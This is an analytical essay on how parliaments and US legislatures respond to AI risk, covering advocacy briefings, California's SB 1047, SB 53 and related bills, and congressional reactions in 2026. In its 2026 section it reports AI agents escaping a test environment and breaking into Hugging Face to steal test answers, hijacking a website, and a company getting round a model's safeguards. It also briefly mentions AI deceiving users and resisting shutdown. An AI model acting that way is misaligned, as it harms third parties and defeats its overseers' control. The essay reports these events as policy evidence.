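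Some gaps in members' knowledge affect the kinds of laws they would think of. British parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. Someone who thinks an engineer wrote the behaviour will assume the company can delete it. Another parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk.

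García Martínez also quotes an American advocate who met at least five congressional offices in December 2024 that were surprised to hear that whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Some of those offices had seats on the Judiciary Committee. Three months earlier, William Saunders had explained the same gap to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The offices may have been on the House Judiciary Committee instead, but testimony does not seem to reach many offices, even those with the most reason to know about it.

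Some evidence of this demand comes from people who were not warning about extinction. After ChatGPT's release, a fellowship programme that places scientists in government recruited a special group of AI experts for Congress. Wagstaff interviewed on 15 August 2023, received an offer three days later, and flew to Washington on 30 August. Even so, she counts only 36 congressional fellows from the programme for about 90 openings. Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023) reports that 28 aides attended a three-day AI workshop at Stanford University that same summer. Stanford was still running the course in August 2026. Stanford has its own interest, since Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for sustained investment in academic research, but that gives it no reason to exaggerate how little aides know.

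### A familiar example

García Martínez contrasts superintelligence with the problems constituents usually bring to an MP, such as a bus service too poor to get them to work. Legislators tend to steer the conversation towards topics they have already come across. The aides Wasil spoke with asked about deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) and how to regulate without losing to China.

A reporter's account of the April 2026 House roundtable, published by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, is a useful check because no advocate wrote it. At the roundtable, James Walkinshaw, whose northern Virginia district is home to many federal employees, worried that federal workers were putting sensitive government data into chatbots. Pornographic fakes also came up.

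Discussing a familiar harm can lead to a conversation about less familiar ones. García Martínez says the spread of sexualised deepfakes made some British parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate and want to understand AI better. But a member who comes to a meeting because of deepfakes may leave planning only a deepfake bill.

### A named authority

When García Martínez told parliamentarians that AI poses an extinction risk, she expected them to ask "How so?", and she lacked the standing to convince them on her own. So she started with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She then handed them the list of signatories, which included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. Parliamentarians scanned the page, and some remarked,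 "Oh, there's even Bill Gates."

Wasil had helped draft that sentence and started using it in his own meetings once it was public. He had expected little from it but later judged that it had more than 100 times the effect of many other things he had done.

Some parliamentarians objected that company heads exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investors. García Martínez answered that scientists without that motive had signed too, that Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees had given up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. But the list gives no probability, so it shows legislators that serious people are worried, but not how worried legislators should be.

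### Cover from colleagues

ControlAI asked each parliamentarian to support a short public statement. When it showed a draft to some MPs and staffers, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". About one in three of the first 70 or so parliamentarians signed. By February 2026 the statement had more than 100 supporters, and by 5 May it had 125, 93 of them at Westminster, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

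The wording may have made signing easier than the advisers assumed, because an MP could sign without personally predicting that anyone will die. Signatories acknowledge that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction a priority, but they themselves claim only that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They also ask the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI.

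García Martínez describes three phases of growth in support. The first supporters were the hardest to get, because nobody wanted to go first. From about 10 supporters to 40 or 50, support grew in step with the number of briefings. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, more constituents wrote in, and parliamentarians the group had never contacted began to get involved.

The published figures fit this account fairly well. Lgonza reports more than 160 meetings and says that about 48.5% of parliamentarians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. That is at most about 80 signatures, so at least 40 of the 125 supporters must have signed without a briefing. ControlAI attributes only 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents, so many of the others who signed without a briefing may have come through colleagues or press coverage. The success rate also seems to have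 risen. If a third of the first 70 parliamentarians signed and 48.5% of about 160 did overall, then about 60% of those met later signed.

Factors other than colleagues could also explain the rise. García Martínez had more practice, AI had become more capable, and some of the first 70 may have signed months after their briefing. But in Adam Zelizer's randomised briefings, information given to one legislator influenced office mates, so an effect of colleagues would not be surprising.

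Party seems to have mattered less than García Martínez expected. She noticed bigger differences between people who had studied computer science, worked on environmental problems or had a child in the technology industry, and those who had not. She also brought recent press articles to meetings, and more often than not parliamentarians asked to keep them. Members can show an article to a sceptical colleague, and it suggests that voters are paying attention.

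### A draft remedy

A British parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask what to do about the problem, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Since then, García Martínez has mentioned possible next steps much earlier in the conversation. Another person in the field commented on her post that serious people now want proposals as well as understanding.

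Congressional aides had asked for the same thing more specifically in 2023, when many wanted to know whether Wasil had draft legislation. He had ideas for a licensing system but no bill, and he came to think that aides would have taken him more seriously if he had brought one. A critic who had worked on AI policy in Washington since 2018 commented on Akash and hath's post that aides get annoyed when someone brings them a new problem and expects them to work out the solution. Wagstaff advises scientists to write a one-page brief and deliver it in person, which is close to what Zelizer did in his experiment.

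Although offices were willing to listen, only about 10% of those Wasil met were thinking of introducing AI legislation or taking a leading role in someone else's. He found about four aides, three Democrats and a Republican, who both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with a bill. Many others thought the danger was real and were glad that somebody else was working on it.

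Scientists who worked inside Congress started instead with existing law when considering remedies. Serena Booth advised the Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, she calls it a common misconception that AI is unregulated. A 1974 law on credit, for example, requires a lender that refuses a loan to explain why. In her view this effectively stops lenders from using deep learning, whose decisions are hard to explain, even though the law never mentions AI.

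Booth also found that two of the seven federal financial regulators, including the agency that oversees mortgages, cannot examine the technology companies that serve the firms they oversee. A committee aide could close that gap with a short amendment, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require defining something that does not exist yet and deciding who would enforce the ban.

ControlAI eventually helped Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports its campaign, draft an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, and he proposed the amendment in March 2026. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened large-scale harm. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

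### Requests to the Congressional Research Service

The research service could be the best check on the advocates' accounts, because offices bring it their own questions. But it does not publish figures on AI requests, and its director, Karen Donfried, has promised to keep the requests confidential.

The Congressional Research Service's public reports offer an indirect clue to what offices ask for. Recent titles include reports on the legal principles of algorithmic discrimination, AI and federal criminal law, and an executive order on advanced AI. Most of these explain existing law to aides, much as Booth's work did. The list also reflects what the service's analysts think is worth writing, and an office worried about extinction may have received a confidential memo instead. Donfried said in a hearing described by the Committee on House Administration that when an office wants an answer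 too quickly for a full memo, her staff may call to ask for "the urgent thing that your boss needs to know".

### Signatures, hearings and what they commit anyone to

In an excerpt from its impact report, ControlAI says its private briefings also led to a series of public hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament (Miotti, 2026). Miotti, who runs the group, testified, as did his colleagues Samuel Buteau and Connor Leahy, the physicist Max Tegmark, and other researchers who have warned about advanced AI. ControlAI lists appearances before two Senate committees and two House committees.

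Official records confirm that some of these hearings took place, but do not show who caused them. According to the House of Commons of Canada, Leahy told a committee that Canada should prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* lists Miotti on a panel with the founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada). That group says in *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada* that it was the first civil society group to do this work in the country and still leads it. The hearings were not all about superintelligence. In a Senate of Canada transcript, the witness before Leahy discussed labels for synthetic media and rules for election periods.

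Buteau, who runs the Canadian campaign, has since published his own figures as Ishual (2026) in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* He reports briefing more than 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025 and says over 40 lawmakers publicly support the group's Canadian statement. That is about 30% of the number he briefed, close to the early British rate.

These rates describe people who agreed to a meeting, often 45 minutes long, about the dangers of AI. Those who never replied to the email are presumably less interested, so the rates are a poor guide to Parliament as a whole. To find out how many parliamentarians changed their minds because of the briefings, ControlAI would have to compare those it briefed with similar ones it did not, which is the kind of comparison Zelizer made.

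Lgonza's article, written by members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a tie it discloses, compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it was among the fastest. That ranking depends on which supporters are counted. Only about 46 of ControlAI's supporters were MPs, or about 35 a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained the support of 192 MPs in about five and a half years, also about 35 a year. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. Both started with an advantage because many MPs already cared about their subjects, so ControlAI's record is still impressive for an unfamiliar cause.

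Signing a statement does not oblige anyone to vote for a bill, but some supporters have gone further. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that it did not support it. Lgonza counts at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI.

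Signatures that commit MPs to very little can still matter if there are enough of them. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began collecting MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion for a climate law. The motion got 412, or 64% of the House of Commons, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign started. ControlAI has signatures from about 46 MPs, or about 7% of the House.

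## Which AI risks have reached the statute book

Some American AI laws deal with harms that have already happened, such as fake sexual images, and others with harms that are only forecast. If legislators respond mainly to past harm, the first group should be larger and demand more of AI companies. It is clearly larger, but it probably does not demand more.

Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, examined 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that wants stronger protection for children. He counted 82 laws on deepfakes in 38 states and ten on chatbots in eight. Only California and New York seem to have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models in that period. Only 33 of the 276 laws put specific duties on AI developers or deployers. Many of the others funded research or training, or punished people who misuse AI.

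### Sexual deepfakes

The federal law on sexual deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, grew out of cases that were easy to describe. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of her and other girls into nude images and posted them on Snapchat. Her family spent almost nine months trying to get the pictures removed, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz took up the case. Cruz introduced the bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar in June 2024, and Berry campaigned for it. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

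The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim asks. Both provisions address what happened to Berry much more directly than the requirement to prove that medicines work addressed the harm from thalidomide. The act puts no duty on the companies that make image generators, and Meta and Snap, which do have to remove images, supported it. Civil liberties groups objected that platforms would delete lawful material to be safe, but no industry fought the bill, so its easy passage doesn't show that victims' stories can overcome determined industry opposition.

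### Teenagers and chatbots

On 16 September 2025, three parents testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son Sewell died by suicide after spending his last months talking to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, had a son in residential treatment who had harmed himself after using the same app. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son Adam died in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

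Raine's written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Raine, 2025), included statistics as well as a personal story. He reported that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam. That count includes any warnings ChatGPT gave, and Raine acknowledged that it had offered hotline numbers. OpenAI has since denied in court that ChatGPT caused the death and said it directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Raine also cited Sam Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might discuss suicide with ChatGPT and then kill themselves. Altman based the estimate on population statistics rather than the company's records, assuming that a tenth of the roughly 15,000 people who die by suicide worldwide each week used ChatGPT.

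Dick Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the full Judiciary Committee had voted unanimously for child safety measures a few years earlier because families had testified. "What was an issue far away came close to home," he said. Most of those bills never became law, however, so the testimony seems to have influenced the committee more than Congress as a whole.

Within weeks of the 2025 hearing, Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies over harm from their products, and Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors. Neither had become law by the spring of 2026.

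California moved faster with SB 243, a bill by State Senator Steve Padilla. It requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise be misled, and to maintain a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. Padilla had campaigned for the bill alongside Garcia. The legislature passed it days before the Senate hearing, so the hearing could not have influenced the votes, though it may have made the bill harder to veto. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025.

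Even after the deaths, legislators did not get everything they asked for. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required regular independent audits, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final version dropped this requirement. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. He said the bill might amount to a total ban on the products for minors.

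### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The best-known attempt to legislate based only on predicted harm is SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener took through the California legislature in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to file safety plans with the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have required them to be able to switch off models under their control.

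Sen. Scott Wiener's side relied mostly on experts and on the companies' own statements. After the veto, his office said that AI developers themselves acknowledge that the risks are "real and rapidly increasing". Opponents argued that forecasts were not enough. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Newsom with colleagues that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

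In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he wrote that any California approach had to be "based on empirical evidence and science", and he contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

His other objections were about scope. SB 1047 covered models according to their cost and the computing used to train them, so it could miss an equally dangerous small, specialised model while imposing strict rules on a large model doing something trivial. This criticism is reasonable but was probably not decisive, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also uses a compute threshold and applies its heaviest duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

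### The expert report and SB 53

Alongside the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to advise on how to regulate AI. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues), came out in June 2025 and did not support or oppose any bill.

The report's most important argument was that evidence-based policy should draw on predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. The analogy is imperfect because physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions, whereas the report says the science of AI evaluation is immature and experts disagree about how likely severe harm is. Still, the report removed one reason for rejecting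 a bill, which was that nothing terrible had happened yet.

It also listed what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that they were needed, and Google had said later versions of Gemini might soon be able to help significantly with serious cyberattacks. Most of this evidence came from the companies' own tests.

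The report recommended that developers disclose more, that outsiders test their models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that someone collect reports of harm after release. In July 2025 Wiener rewrote SB 53, a narrower bill he had already introduced, to follow these recommendations. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers, as Nolan (2025) notes in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*. The California Governor's Office (2025) announced the signing on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

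The same sponsor and the same governor thus produced opposite results within a year, but the new test scores were not the only thing that had changed. The bill had become much weaker, and Anthropic endorsed it before the final votes. In July the US Senate had also voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Because these changes happened together, it is unclear whether the new evidence persuaded Newsom to sign or only gave him a respectable explanation for signing a bill he now found acceptable.

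### What disappeared on the way

New York went through a similar process. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores, in June 2025. According to Hayden, the bill required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which includes 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators amend it to more closely match SB 53. The amendments seem to have removed the ban on release and kept the reporting deadline.

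On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the safety of AI systems. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, gives a deadline of 1 January 2028 and makes the assessments sound compulsory. However, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting audits that state law requires, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

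| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | File with the attorney general | Publish and follow | No new duty |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audit | Every year | In an earlier draft, later dropped | Voluntary assessment, plus rules for auditors |
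| Penalties | For harm or imminent threats, among other things | For breaking the law's own rules | None for developers who decline an assessment |
| New oversight board | Yes | No | No |

The laws that passed kept the parts of SB 1047 that produce information, such as whistleblower protection and a duty to report incidents. They dropped the parts that would have let the state stop a developer from doing something, and with them most of the power to act on what a whistleblower reveals.

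Legislators also removed audits from bills about harms that had already occurred. They cut them from SB 243, which followed Sewell's death, and from a bill on biased health care software, just as they did from SB 53, which responded to forecasts. A lack of proven harm cannot explain all three cuts. Opposition from the companies is a more likely explanation, which gives some support to the view that politics decides the outcome.

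Among the opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, without agreed standards or sanctions for misconduct. The committee's analysis treats this as the main obstacle, and SB 813 and AB 1405 address it by creating standards and a register. Neither bill requires frontier developers to hire an auditor, but together they make it harder to argue in future debates that no qualified auditors exist. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, still opposed them, warning that California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still being developed.

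McNerney defended SB 813 by noting that it put into law a recommendation of Newsom's expert panel and by saying that "just this week" people had learned that powerful AI systems posed real threats to humanity. He did not name the source, though an Anthropic researcher had resigned that week with a warning about extinction. The news came too late to explain most of the legislature's work, since the Senate had approved an earlier version of the bill by 31 votes to 7 before July. Newsom's reasoning had also changed. In his 2024 veto message he asked for science and fact, whereas in his signing statement, which MLex quotes in *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), he referred to the technology's "scale and potential consequences".

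### How much evidence a law needs

The veto was part of a wider argument about the standard of proof for AI laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare under Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly. Legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

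In 2024 Bommasani and 16 others published a statement, hosted by Stanford RegLab, warning that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They wanted research and more openness from companies first, and they wanted policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The laboratory trial of beginners with and without AI was an attempt to measure this added risk. The statement came out during the debate over SB 1047, and Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, observed that many of those calling for evidence-based policy were critics of the bill.

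In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that demanding too much of it before acting can prevent anyone from collecting it.

If legislators wait for proof that companies hold, those companies can influence when a law passes. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers routinely advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents can be used in court.

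Casper and colleagues then argue that the public evidence is lopsided because some effects are easier to measure than others, companies fund much of the research, and an unprecedented failure leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. This history shows that people can abuse such calls, but not that everyone who makes them is doing so. They also complain that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 statement had company ties that it did not list, but those ties don't show that the five were abusing such calls. The signatories later added a note saying that some had other affiliations.

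Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, like a requirement to print nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues concede that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registering models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine in full and five in part, while the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

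The two sides are close on these process rules. Bommasani and colleagues also argue in their 2025 report that policy should generate evidence, and most of their recommendations have a counterpart among the 15. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of what AI researchers in many countries agree on, also recommends that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers. The two sides disagree over what to do about substantive rules, like SB 1047's shutdown requirement, while the evidence is still coming in. Casper and colleagues do not say how much evidence would justify such a rule, and Bommasani and colleagues do not say how large a marginal risk has to be to justify one.

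Critics of process rules object to the cost of compliance and argue that a company can comply on paper while revealing little. Both objections deserve more weight than Casper and colleagues give them. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible beside the dangers of AI, which is plausible for a company with billions in revenue but less so for a small one, or for one facing different rules in several states. They answer the second objection by saying that courts and outsiders should be able to compare each developer's documents with its competitors'. SB 53 requires publication, but without audits, outsiders have few ways to check whether what a company publishes is complete.

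The parents' testimony concerned harms that had already happened, but it still supports the point about who holds the evidence. Raine said his family found the conversations "by chance", when they got into Adam's phone looking for signs of bullying. He wrote to senators that no company should be able to use fine print "to conceal evidence of harm to children" (*Questions for the Record*, Raine, 2025). Doe told the senators that Character.AI had forced her family into private arbitration and had argued that a contract capped its liability at $100. When Senator Chris Coons of Delaware asked what hinders independent research, Torney replied for the child advocacy group Common Sense Media that platforms' terms of service create legal uncertainty for testers (*Questions for the Record*, Torney, 2025). If a family needs luck to discover what happened to its own child, legislators who wait for well-documented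 harm may not get it, because companies have little reason to supply the evidence.

Gathering evidence first worked for ozone, where a law that mostly called for research came years before the strict limits. Better evidence can also weaken the case for a law, as it did with recombinant DNA. Casper and colleagues make a similar point in response to the worry that disclosure leads to heavier regulation, arguing that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded people.

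### Whether stronger laws need an incident

Legislatures have passed laws on forecast harms before those harms occurred, mostly requiring disclosure and checks. AI laws therefore do not always come after people have been harmed. This fits the history of ozone and the Year 2000 bug, on which Congress's early laws were similarly mild.

In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which follows SB 53 in most respects but goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill went to Governor JB Pritzker, who had signalled that he would sign it. The legislature voted two months before an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, so that incident cannot explain the bill, but Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos Preview in April might have helped. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, so it shows that a warning can produce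 audits when the largest companies don't object, but it is little evidence of what happens when they do.

Legislators may refuse to impose a rule that companies strongly oppose, such as a power to block a release, until an AI system has hurt people, but this claim still needs testing. A single law of that kind, passed over developers' objections before any such incident, would refute it. Confirming it would be harder. If these bills keep failing and one passes soon after a disaster, the disaster may have caused the change, or support may already have been growing. To tell which, a researcher would need a record from before the incident of the bill's text, its sponsors, the committee votes and each company's position. A sudden jump in votes while the text and the companies' positions stayed the same would be strong evidence that the incident caused the change.

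Comparing chatbot bills with frontier bills would also help, because chatbots already have victims. If harm makes strong rules possible, the same requirement should survive more often in chatbot bills. Up to July 2026 the evidence pointed slightly the other way. California had enacted no AI audit requirement in either group, while Illinois legislators had passed one for frontier models. Two bills before California's legislature that month would have required annual audits of companion chatbots. A few cases can't settle the question, and companies' changing attitude to audits complicates the comparison, but AB 1064 shows that even the deaths of children did not guarantee that a governor would sign the stronger bill.

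## 2026 as a test: a capability disclosure, a rogue-agent incident and an insider's resignation

Between April and September 2026, members of Congress saw three kinds of evidence about the most capable AI models. Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems, and a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. The same president, party leaders and members reacted to all three, which makes them easier to compare than the ozone and climate warnings, which came in different decades. It still isn't an experiment, because members who read about the resignation already knew about the break-in, and an election was approaching.

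| Month | Evidence | What members of Congress did | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | Voiced alarm, including at a House roundtable | Public position, possibly bills |
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | Wrote letters, proposed two bipartisan bills within two days | Bill introduced |
| September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Made statements in both parties, revived older bills, held a private briefing | Bill introduced, with more members taking a position |

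None of the three had led to a federal law by 4 December 2026.

### April: Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did. The announcement was closer to a test result than to an incident, and Anthropic had tested the model itself. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* credits the news with waking "the sleeping giant that is Congress". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said AI's advances were plainly exponential, though he mentioned productivity gains first.

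At the House roundtable that month, Eli Crane asked whether people might be engineering their own destruction. But the bipartisan Senate bill in the news on 28 April, the CHATBOT Act from Cruz and Brian Schatz of Hawaii, was about children. It would make AI companies build "family accounts" so that parents could control how children use chatbots (Axios, *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). Bereaved parents had already testified about chatbots, while the danger from Mythos Preview was still a forecast, so the harm view would have predicted a bill on chatbots rather than one on Mythos Preview.

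The executive branch moved faster. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Mythos alarmed security officials and financial regulators, and that the Trump administration then markedly changed its hands-off approach. In early June the president ordered agencies to strengthen their networks and create a classified process for judging how well new models can hack. The order also invited companies to give the government access to their models 30 days before release.

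Later that week Amazon found a way round the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos. The government responded with export controls that forced Anthropic to disable both models for everyone, including its own staff, for about two weeks. OpenAI also said the government had asked it to delay GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released widely on 9 July.

The strictest step came after another company defeated a safeguard, which is close to a demonstration. This is some of the better evidence that a demonstration can persuade officials to act, even in an administration that had arrived intending to dismantle AI rules. But these officials were not legislators, and they already had the power to act. Export controls need no vote in Congress, just as the Transportation Security Administration needed no new law in 2021 to make pipeline companies report attacks. Under its own terms, the June order also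 could not be read as permission for mandatory licensing, so the administration may have changed its conduct more than its view of regulation.

### July: the Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had got into its systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

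According to Kahn and Forlini, some safety specialists had long expected that governments would not act before a "Three Mile Island for AI". The rogue-agent incident was much smaller. It harmed a company and injured nobody, so it was closer to a near miss than a disaster, but it was an actual loss of control, which had previously been only a forecast.

Members of Congress proposed two bipartisan bills within two days, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy after doing something its developer had not intended. Six House members proposed the other bill, which would require developers to submit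 their most powerful models to independent security auditors.

Two days is very little time to write a bill, so the sponsors probably had some of the text already. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had already called for the National Security Agency to test the most powerful models before release. The incident strengthened his argument, and he said afterwards that it was "precisely why" such testing was necessary.

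On 31 July, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they worried that OpenAI seemed to have missed the attack while it was happening. They also pointed out that safeguards against misuse can stop defenders from using a model to investigate an attack.

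On 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar of Texas and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions in a letter published by Casar's office (2026). They asked when the company had first learned of the break-in, whether anyone had warned it of the risk, how often in the past year its models had exceeded their permitted limits, and how many of those cases it had disclosed. They ended by asking what OpenAI still did not know. Most of what the members knew came from the two companies' statements and from reporters, and OpenAI held nearly all the other information. The incident persuaded them to ask for evidence, and to call for hearings and federal rules, before they had a clear account of what had gone wrong.

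By early September their requests had produced little. In *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) reported on 4 September that no committee seemed to be preparing a hearing. An aide told her that the requests had disappeared "into the August recess void". The Senate was away until 14 September, and House leaders had just cut two weeks from the calendar so that members could campaign. Members also had to deal with a large budget bill, a war with Iran and several ethics scandals. On 4 September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May, and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it.

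Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to undergo outside audits and report incidents (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### September: Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. He accused both companies of racing ahead irresponsibly in a post that spread quickly on X. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

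Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) found that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings by staff at the two companies and included members who seldom push hard on AI. Democrats led the calls for new rules, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked House Speaker Mike Johnson for a special session.

A broader reaction does not necessarily mean that many members had changed their minds. Of the Republicans Reuters names, Moran had co-written the kill switch bill in July, and Cruz was already working on his own bill. The resignation seems to have given them an occasion to speak. Luna's request for a special session is more likely to reflect a new interest, but it does not commit her to any particular rule.

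Josh Hawley's letter to OpenAI is the best document for judging how the different kinds of evidence worked together. Hawley opened a subcommittee investigation and sent Sam Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October. The immediate reason was OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face incident, which Hawley complained had redacted important details. According to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, he also told Altman that three Anthropic researchers had that week put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

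Hawley had heard a similar number from William Saunders at the insiders' hearing in 2024, when the senators showed little interest in it. Two years later, Hawley repeated a forecast of about the same size in an official letter.

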